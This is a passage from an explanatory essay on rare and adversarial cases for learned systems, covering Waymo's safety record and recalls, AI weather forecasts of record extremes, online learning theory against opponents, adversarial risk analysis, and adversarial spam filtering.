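The comparison has other limits. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown if the police report hasn't arrived by publication, so the count of serious crashes could be slightly low.

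Researchers outside Waymo have also found that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

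The IIHS researchers complained that companies other than Waymo don't publish their mileage, and they had to judge which crashes people would have reported. Using insurance records avoids the need for that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

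### Floods, school buses and closed lanes

Over the same period, Waymo's cars kept making mistakes that few human drivers would make. The recall after the April flood covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA. The car had recognised the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

School buses caused a longer-running problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the recall in December 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

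Waymo's cars also drove into construction zones on freeways. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software so that cars would recognise such zones better and slow down if they might be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

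The repair did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. A day later, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a repair at the end of the month.

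Another recall on the same day covered the same 4,488 vehicles and concerned hand signals. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

Drivers have dealt with closed lanes, school buses and traffic police for generations, and Waymo's engineers certainly knew about all of them. The arrangement was unfamiliar, such as a gap between two cones or an officer who disappears for a moment behind something. Failures recurred after repairs, which suggests that each repair covered a narrower kind of case than the engineers thought. Because it is hard to decide what counts as one kind of hazard, any count of "known hazards" looks more complete than it is.

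### How both can be true

The crash rates and the recalls are consistent because they cover different events. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves it without touching anything doesn't appear in the crash table. Waymo said none of the closed-lane events in its November recall led to a collision or an injury.

Even if all eleven closed-lane incidents had hurt someone, Waymo's cars would still have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In the first half of 2026 they drove about 15 million miles a month in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. At that pace they would have covered about 20 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance on city streets, and Waymo's cars about 13. Eleven more would have brought Waymo's total to 24, about a third of the human figure.

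The average is low because the cars avoid the crashes that people have most often. Over the 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15, and 72 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with Waymo's two. A computer doesn't drive drunk, tired or distracted, as people do. Its own odd mistakes would have to be very common to cancel out an advantage this large.

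That is a good argument for letting the cars drive, but it doesn't make the odd mistakes harmless. A car driving at speed through a construction zone could kill several workers at once, and eleven incidents without a collision say little about how often that would happen. By the rule of three, eleven harmless incidents are compatible with a chance of harm of up to about 24% each time. (The approximation 3/*n* is a little high for so small an *n*, and gives 27%.)

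The mistakes also come in clusters. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Every car runs much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. Seven Waymo cars in one construction zone are therefore closer to one observation than to seven, and a formula that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. The worst day for such a fleet may also be much worse than its average suggests.

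### New cities and freeways

Waymo keeps changing the distribution of cases that its cars meet. It opened freeways to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (CyberGuy, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). A year later, it had opened them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before the November ban, it was planning driverless tests on Dallas freeways. In July, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver has snow, which neither side of the crash comparison includes.

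A small change to the formula for the missing mass shows what this does. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of kind *i* on the old roads, where the company collected its *n* cases, and *q<sub>i</sub>* its probability on the new ones. The chance that a case on the new roads is of an unseen kind is then

Σ *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a kind never occurs on the old roads, *p<sub>i</sub>* is zero and its term stays at *q<sub>i</sub>* no matter how large *n* gets. For example, a car would learn nothing about closed freeway ramps from another hundred million miles on city streets.

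Suppose a fleet has driven enough in cities that only 0.01% of its encounters there are new to it. The company then moves 10% of its driving to freeways, where 2% of encounters are of kinds not found on city streets. The missing mass rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.21%, which is 21 times as high as before. It starts to fall again as the fleet collects freeway data.

The company causes this distribution shift through its own decisions, so it can reverse it. Keeping cars off freeways, or out of certain neighbourhoods during storms, immediately removes part of the tail without any learning, but it limits where the taxis can go. Companies can also train on simulated rare driving scenarios, though someone has to think of the scenarios or build a program that generates them.

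A critic of Waymo could fairly conclude that the 95% figure is no evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways or in snow, and Waymo doesn't claim that it is. It would be a mistake to assume that a car with a good safety record on one set of roads will be as safe on any other.

### Storms missing from the training data

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test, because researchers can control what data a model is trained on. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, which apply whether or not a similar storm has happened before. AI weather models instead learn from a few decades of past weather, and now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on standard measures.

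Record-breaking weather is the part of the tail that is always missing from local data, because it is more extreme than anything observed there before. In an unchanging climate, each of *n* + 1 years is equally likely to have the hottest day, so the chance that next year breaks an *n*-year record is 1/(*n* + 1). After 39 years of data, that chance is 2.5% at any one place, so about 25 of a thousand widely scattered weather stations would set a record the next year. Global warming makes new heat records more frequent than this.

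Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a model handles events without precedent in its training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the data may not include one. They retrained FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, then gave it the weather that had preceded real Category 5 storms. The model predicted storms far weaker than the real ones because it did not generalize from weak cyclones to strong ones.

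They also trained versions on data that left out the strong storms from only one ocean region. These versions showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

A model may also do well on average but badly on a rare pattern that appears in its data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an early Chinese AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted their tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

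### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A larger test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, 2026), at first seemed to confirm that AI fails beyond the range of its data. As *Beyond the record* (2026) describes, the team identified local records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked at later events that broke them. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the usual standard for physics-based models. The physics-based forecast did better on all three kinds of record.

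Several groups have since challenged the conclusion, mostly over what a single-valued forecast means. Suppose a model's information implies a 30% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the local record is 40°C. Developers usually train such AI models to minimize average squared error, which makes the mean, 37.8°C, the best single forecast. The model will never forecast a record in this situation, even though it has the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes show 42°C. This difference partly explains why the physics-based model looks better at predicting records.

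*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore compared the same three AI models and the same ECMWF forecast after using a statistical method to turn each model's single values into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed when the threshold was high enough to count as a record.

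Newer AI models produce their own probabilities by generating many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these models with ECMWF's own set of forecasts. The AI models were better at predicting extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every forecast length tested, and they missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result.

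The results for cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. The two that forecasters use daily improved on ECMWF's ensemble forecasts, and by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. But the storm strengths they predicted still followed the pattern of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used to train most such models. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds, so a model trained on it can have the same weakness, however many storms the training data include.

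AI weather models therefore don't always fail when heat exceeds past records. Sun and colleagues' result still stands, because they removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data, whereas a local record usually has precedents somewhere else. A record temperature in Siberia may be normal for a summer afternoon in Spain. A model that can apply what it learned in one place to another needs far less data than simply counting kinds would suggest. Nobody seems to have repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment with the newest models, so it isn't clear how much better they would do without any precedent.

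### A cone on the bonnet

Hurricanes form regardless of how well a model forecasts them, but robotaxis also meet people who look for ways to stop them. In the summer of 2023, California regulators were deciding whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their paid services in San Francisco. Activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet stopped it until somebody removed the cone. They published videos showing how to do it and invited others to join in.

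Traffic cones can produce both kinds of unfamiliar case, even in the same city. The cones that Waymo's cars drove between in May 2026 belong to the natural long tail, because road workers put them where the road needed work and would have done the same if every passing car had had a human driver. The cones that protesters put on bonnets are adversarial novelty. The protesters used them because they made the software stop the car, and would have had to look for something else if the software had ignored cones.

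As with the British bank fraud, earlier records did not predict what followed. A Good–Turing estimate would have included cones on bonnets in the tiny total probability it assigns to all unseen events, but once the videos were out, the frequency of cones on bonnets depended on how many people had a cone and the time to place it.

The companies couldn't train the cars to drive on, either, because a car with an unknown object on its bonnet, perhaps in front of its sensors, probably should stop. The protesters were exploiting a safety feature, and weakening it would have made accidents more likely. The companies' best protection was that the trick took so much effort, since somebody had to walk up to each car and put a cone on it.

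## What changes in theory when an opponent picks the cases?

When the missing mass is 0.07%, a car meets an unseen kind of case by chance about once in 1,400 encounters. An opponent who finds one such kind that the software can't handle can present it every time until somebody fixes the software. The software and the possible cases are the same in both situations, which differ only in how the cases are chosen.

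Average-case performance is how well a model does on cases drawn at random, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the cases hardest for it. The gap between the two depends on what the model has to learn and how precisely an opponent can pick out those hardest cases.

### The threshold game

Suppose a low bridge has an unknown clearance between 4 and 5 metres. Lorries with heights in that range arrive one at a time. A learner predicts whether each lorry will fit, then sees whether it does. The clearance must lie between the heights of the tallest lorry that has fitted and the shortest that hasn't, so the learner guesses that it is halfway between the two.

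If the heights are random and evenly spread, then after *n* lorries the nearest height on either side of the true clearance is about 1/*n* metres away. The learner's guess is off by about 1/(2*n*) metres on average, and 1/(2*n*) is also the chance of getting the next lorry wrong. After 1,000 lorries, that chance is one in 2,000. These chances add up to about seven mistakes in the first million lorries and about a third of a mistake in the second million.

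Now suppose an opponent sends the lorries and, for simplicity, that the clearance can take only 1,024 values. He sends a lorry whose height is in the middle of the range still in doubt. Whether the learner predicts that the lorry will fit or get stuck, the opposite happens, and 512 values remain. The next lorry leaves 256, the one after that 128, and the tenth leaves one, by which point the learner has made ten mistakes.

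The opponent can contradict the learner's predictions even with a real bridge, whose height is fixed, if he can predict what the learner will do. He works out the whole exchange beforehand and picks a bridge whose clearance agrees with all ten answers.

The learner can limit itself to ten mistakes by always predicting what most of the remaining clearances imply, since each mistake then rules out at least half of them. With about a million possible clearances, the limit is 20 mistakes, and each further doubling adds one. On a continuous line there is always another midpoint, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) describes the game as a binary search in which the opponent uses ever more precision to stay inside the region the learner is unsure about.

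Real computers store heights with finite precision, not as points on a continuous line. If each height is a 64-bit number, the opponent can force at most 64 mistakes. More generally, a learner that chooses among *N* rules, one of which is always right, can limit its mistakes to log<sub>2</sub> *N*. This guarantee is much weaker for large models. A model with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can represent up to 2<sup>16 billion</sup> rules, so the guarantee is only that it will make no more than 16 billion mistakes.

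The bridge stays the same throughout, and a single number describes the situation completely, so it is perfectly stable if "stable" means having fixed rules. Yet on a continuous line, the learner is almost always right about random lorries and always wrong about the ones the opponent picks. Fixed rules therefore aren't enough to make a situation easy for a learned system.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

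Theorists measure how hard it is to learn from random cases by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. Height cut-offs for lorries have a VC dimension of 1, because a single lorry may fit or get stuck depending on the clearance, but no clearance lets the taller of two lorries through and stops the shorter one. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate any three points in every possible way, unless the points are in a row, but can't do this for any four.

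If the VC dimension is *d* and some available rule is always right, a learner's error after *n* random cases is at most about *d*/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the bridge, *d* = 1.

When an opponent picks the cases, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on every deterministic learner while the opponent's answers still agree with one of the available rules. It is 10 when the rule is a cut-off with 1,024 possible values, and infinite when the cut-off can fall anywhere on a continuous line.

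The VC dimension requires one set of cases that works for every combination of answers, while the Littlestone dimension lets each case depend on the answers so far, as when a spammer rewrites a message after seeing it blocked. The Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension and can be far larger. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, it is infinite for neural networks too, and people often conclude from this that learning against an opponent is impossible.

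### Regret and the value of being unpredictable

So far, some available rule has always been right. Usually none is, and theorists then measure regret, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If the learner uses rule *h<sub>t</sub>* in round *t*, and the right answer for case *x<sub>t</sub>* is *y<sub>t</sub>*, then over *T* rounds

Regret = (number of rounds where *h<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) ≠ *y<sub>t</sub>*) − min<sub>*h*</sub> (number of rounds where *h*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) ≠ *y<sub>t</sub>*)

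A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, because the extra mistakes per round then shrink towards zero.

No predictable learner can achieve this against an opponent who controls the answers. Suppose there are only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". In each round, the opponent works out the learner's prediction and makes the opposite answer correct. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has made 10,000 mistakes. One of the two rules has been right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

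A learner that randomises can do much better. The Hedge method gives each rule a weight based on its record and draws a rule at random according to the weights. The opponent may know the weights but must choose the case before the draw. With *N* rules and *T* rounds, the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2), which is about 59 for two rules and 10,000 rounds.

Low regret can still mean poor performance. If the best fixed rule is wrong half the time, a learner with no regret is too. Regret is also measured on cases that the opponent aimed at the learner, not at the fixed rule. If a mail company had used the fixed rule all along, the spammer would have written different spam, so low regret doesn't show that the company did as well as it would have done with that rule.

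Randomising also protects less well if the opponent can easily try again. A filter that randomly lets a certain wording through 10% of the time will still pass about 100,000 of a million copies.

### Does randomness help without an opponent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, is suspicious of any claim that randomness improves an algorithm. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he examines a proof that seems to show such an improvement. The algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of *n* experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves the weight of every expert who gets a case wrong.

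The basic version follows the side with more weight. Whenever it makes a mistake, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total drops to three-quarters or less. After *M* mistakes it is at most *n*(3/4)<sup>*M*</sup>. An expert who has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>, and the total can't be smaller than that. If the best expert has made *m* mistakes, then

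(1/2)<sup>*m*</sup> ≤ *n*(3/4)<sup>*M*</sup>, and therefore *M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log<sub>2</sub> *n*)

The randomised version picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the basic version makes at most about 250 mistakes, and the randomised one makes at most about 145 in expectation.

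Yudkowsky objects that the two limits assume different opponents. The basic version faces one who can predict its every choice, while the randomised version faces one who can't see its random numbers. If the opponent gets a copy of those numbers, the randomised version's better limit no longer holds. He predicts that the basic version will do better on ordinary problems, where no opponent is predicting the algorithm's choices. A reader simulated experts with independent errors and found that it did.

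A deck of cards that is 70% blue and 30% red illustrates his point. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time. Someone who guesses blue at random 70% of the time, and red otherwise, is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that randomness never helps on average when the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, because a random mixture of strategies can't do better than the best strategy in it. But a programmer often doesn't know those probabilities. Suppose exactly a quarter of the bits in a string are ones, and a program has to find out whether they are all in the left half or all in the right half. With a million bits, any fixed order of search may need 250,001 looks, because the ones may be in the places it checks last. A program that looks at random places needs about four looks on average, however the ones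 are arranged.

Yudkowsky answered that "worst case" here really means a superintelligent adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson didn't dispute this. He doesn't think the world is adversarial, but he wants programs that would work even if it were.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt mostly sided with Aaronson in *The Power of Noise* (Steinhardt, 2014). He pointed out that a rock-paper-scissors player should randomise against anyone who is better at the game, and that such opponents are common. He also argued that assuming inputs follow a certain distribution is a problem even without an opponent, because nobody can check the assumption from a single input and any larger program that uses the code inherits it.

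A method's worst case can be common even when no opponent picks the cases. A simple version of the quicksort sorting method is slowest on lists that are already in order. Such lists would almost never occur if all orders were equally likely, but they are common in practice because people keep their lists sorted, and they would be just as common if the software used a different method. Shuffling each list before sorting it fixes the problem.

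The philosopher Thomas Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* (2019) that the case against randomising assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how one chooses. Checking that assumption means applying the dependence test to decisions. An opponent who learns a player's strategy before moving breaks the assumption, so randomising helps against him.

Icard also defends randomising in two situations without an opponent: when there is no time to think further and the best option found so far involves chance, and when memory is limited. As an example of limited memory, suppose a coin comes up heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and an agent that can remember only its current guess has to decide which. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but hardly better than chance by 500,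 because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have shown tails. If the agent instead has about a 3% chance of returning to the 99% guess after each later heads, it stays right at least 77% of the time.

Yudkowsky is therefore right when the distribution is known and fixed and the agent has enough time and memory. He also accepts that randomness helps against an opponent who can predict one's moves. The remaining dispute is about how to treat the many situations where there is no attacker but the distribution is unknown. Aaronson and Steinhardt have the stronger argument there, because a random choice takes little computation and a wrong assumption about the inputs can hurt performance badly.

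### Opponents who can't aim exactly

The endless mistakes at the bridge require an opponent who can choose each case with perfect precision. Smoothed analysis studies what happens when those choices are slightly imprecise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented it to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, is fast in practice even though it takes exponentially long on some specially constructed problems.

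*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses a version in which the opponent chooses a probability distribution in each round, and the case is drawn at random from it. The opponent can base this choice on everything that has happened so far. But the distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning its density is never more than 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. The opponent can therefore put all the probability on a region that makes up a fraction σ of all possibilities, but not on a smaller one. If σ is 1, the cases are uniformly random, and as σ approaches zero, the opponent comes closer to being able to pick the exact case.

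At the bridge, σ = 0.001 means that the opponent can control a lorry's height to within a millimetre. After 10 mistakes, the range of heights still in doubt is about a millimetre wide, so the opponent can send a lorry whose height falls in it nearly every time. After 20 mistakes, the range is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and at most one lorry in 1,000 will fall in it.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension *d*. If *L* is the Littlestone dimension, the lowest achievable regret grows as follows, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

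| Who picks the cases | Regret over *T* rounds | For a cut-off on a continuous line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | √(*Td*) | √*T* |
| An opponent with imperfect aim | √(*Td* ln(1/σ)) | √(*T* ln(1/σ)) |
| An opponent with perfect aim | √(*TL*) | In proportion to *T* |

Regret grows with the square root of ln(1/σ), so an opponent who improves his aim from a millimetre to a thousandth of a millimetre doubles the logarithm but raises the regret by only about 41%. Over a million rounds, the regret is √(ln 1,000) ≈ 2.6 times what it would be with random cases if he can aim to a millimetre, and 3.7 times if he can aim a thousand times better. *Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) had already shown that for rules that divide space with a flat boundary, even exponentially small noise in the opponent's moves makes an unlearnable problem learnable.

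The proof compares the opponent's cases with a larger set of random ones. If we draw somewhat more than 1/σ cases uniformly at random in every round, we can arrange the draws so that the opponent's case is almost certainly among them. He can therefore do little more than choose the worst case from each random batch. If a small region is so unlikely that it contains few of the random cases across all rounds, it can contain few of the opponent's cases too, however he adapts his choices to what he has seen.

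How precisely a real opponent can aim depends on the medium. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign can't control the light or the camera's angle and distance, but a spammer controls every character of a message. If a message has 1,000 characters and there are 100 possible characters, choosing it exactly corresponds to σ = 1/100<sup>1,000</sup>. Because the regret depends on the logarithm of 1/σ, which is about 4,600, it is in theory only about 68 times what it would be with random messages. But *d* is very large for a modern language model, so the guarantee may mean little in practice.

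The method may also be impossible to run. In their 2020 paper, Haghtalab and colleagues apply Hedge to a finite set of rules that approximates all the others. To come within 1% for a VC dimension of 100, that set may need up to (41/0.01)<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>361</sup>, rules. The guarantees also assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every round and adjusts at once. If a company updates its spam filter only once a month, a spammer can repeat whatever works until the next update.

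### Can an opponent's move have a probability?

None of these guarantees requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. A government dividing a budget among possible targets seems to need such estimates, and American risk analysts have argued for years about whether they make sense.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council to review it. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found several faults, including a failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. An appendix to the review's report contrasts the DHS model, which describes what terrorists might do, with models that recommend investments on the assumption that an intelligent attacker will respond to them.

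*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposed a three-stage model called defender–attacker–defender. The defender decides how to invest, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. For example, a government might stockpile a vaccine, a terrorist might then choose a germ and a city, and the government would decide how to use its stock. Chance affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. But the attacker's move is a decision, so an analyst can work out how it would change if the government invested differently.

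Ezell and colleagues argued that attackers don't need such special treatment. They defended the standard method, which calculates risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences. They would have experts estimate the probability of an attack partly from its technical difficulty. Their approach gives a single figure for every threat, so a government can compare terrorism with floods.

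Brown and Cox use examples of attackers who know the defender's ranking to show how an estimate can be self-defeating. They object to the formula even when the estimates are secret. An attacker may wait for a day when his chance of success is high, so the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs depends on his patience, which isn't in the formula. They also invented the following record of past attacks.

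| Attacks that succeeded | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly used it. Both groups succeed about twice as often with plan B. A defender who has only the totals will spend her money on stopping plan A, and if her new defences drive attackers to switch to plan B, more attacks will succeed. Totals can mislead in the same way in medicine, when doctors give one treatment mostly to the sickest patients, but here the defender's own decision can cause attackers to switch plans.

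Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation instead. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that are consistent with what she knows, then chooses the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In their earlier example, plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. If he learns that both will work, he picks A. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

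| Defence | He can test neither plan | He can test plan B | He can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding only A is worse than either alternative in every column. The robust choice is to guard both, because at worst it leads to 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But guarding both doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't test anything.

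By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker who can test both plans succeeds with probability 0.72, compared with 0.6 for one who can test neither. This doesn't support their further claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can test both. They argue that such an attacker will stay at home if neither plan would work, and he does attack less often.

### Estimating what an attacker will choose

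Adversarial risk analysis still assigns probabilities to attacks, but derives them from a model of how the attacker chooses. Rios and Rios Insua apply it to several simple conflicts in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender is unsure of the attacker's goals, his estimates of success and his expectations about her defences, so she assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each. A computer then draws one set of values, works out which attack would best suit an attacker with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. If one attack is best in 70% of the runs, she gives it a probability of 70%.

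Standard game theory usually avoids the need for this by assuming common knowledge: both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on the probabilities of what they don't know. Rios and Rios Insua consider that unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide as much as they can. Without common knowledge, the defender faces a regress, because the attacker's choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. They recommend that she follow this chain for as long as she has relevant information. At the next step, she should treat the possibilities as about equally likely, then check that her conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption.

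In one of their examples, a defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. An attack on a site fails with a probability equal to the site's share of the resources. The attacker doesn't know the division, and she believes he overestimates the share at site 1. She can move resources, but he will see how much she moves. According to the analysis, she should move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2. He will probably still think site 2 is weaker, so she expects him to attack it with probability 94%, although it now has 65% of the resources. If she moved much more, he would realise that site 1 had become the easier target.

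By her estimates, the attack fails with probability 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 63%. Leaving the resources equally divided would guarantee only 50%, whatever the attacker believes. But if he learns the true division, he will attack site 1, and the attack will fail only 35% of the time. The extra 13 percentage points therefore depend on her being right about what he believes.

Adversarial risk analysis partly supports both sides of the dispute. Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can assign a probability to an attacker's move. But that probability depends on her own decision, as Brown and Cox insist, so she has to recalculate it for each defence she considers.

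A defender who knows the attacker's possible plans but not their probabilities faces what Gigerenzer calls ambiguity. Robust optimisation limits the damage without using probabilities, while adversarial risk analysis estimates them and treats the problem as one of risk. Those estimates may be wrong, so robust optimisation is safer when the defender has poor information about the attacker.

Both methods need a list of possible attacks, and the threshold game assumes that every lorry's height lies on a known line. An attacker who invents a new plan puts the defender in a large world, where nobody can complete the list. A robotaxi company listing possible attacks in early 2023 could have included hackers, vandals and people jumping in front of its cars, but missed the possibility that someone would disable a car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

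## What has happened in spam, fraud and content moderation?

In the threshold game, the opponent wants only a wrong prediction and can send as many lorries as he likes for free. A spammer selling pills must spend time or money on every search for a new wording, and that wording must still persuade somebody to buy. Thieves who use stolen cards and people who spread banned videos face similar limits.

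### Spam as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made these costs part of the theory. In their game, a filter scores each message and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The spammer can alter his messages first, but each alteration has a cost, and each message that gets through earns him a fixed amount. He looks for the least costly changes that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than he would gain. Blocking a legitimate message is much worse for the mail company than letting spam through, so Dalvi and colleagues made the first error 10, 100 or 1,000 times as costly as the second.

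The filter was a naive Bayes model, the standard type at the time, which adds up the evidence word by word. Each word contributes about

ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail))

A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 2.3 points to a message's spam score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 2.3. If a message is 6 points over the threshold, a spammer can get it through by adding three words of the second kind.

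Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They let the spammer make up to 20 changes to each message. They also built a second filter designed to account for these changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. A message that falls just under the spam threshold because of a few oddly scholarly words then looks suspicious, because a spammer trying to change as few words as possible would stop there.

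| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the standard filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words and pays by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter even blocked fewer legitimate messages when the spammer added words (none instead of two). It is designed on the assumption that the spammer disguises his spam, so it treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as more likely to be legitimate.

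These results are close to a best case for the defender. The spammer knew exactly how the standard filter worked but didn't know that the mail company had replaced it. The new filter's designers also knew what kind of change he would make and what he would have to give up to make it.

In the same experiments, Dalvi and colleagues also tested filters trained on the linguistics list on a different collection, in which the legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. These filters did only slightly worse than ones trained on that collection. The standard filter therefore handled an ordinary distribution shift, yet it missed every spam message once an opponent chose 20 words based on its weights. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods that track gradual change in the data don't solve this, because they don't allow the change to depend on the filter.

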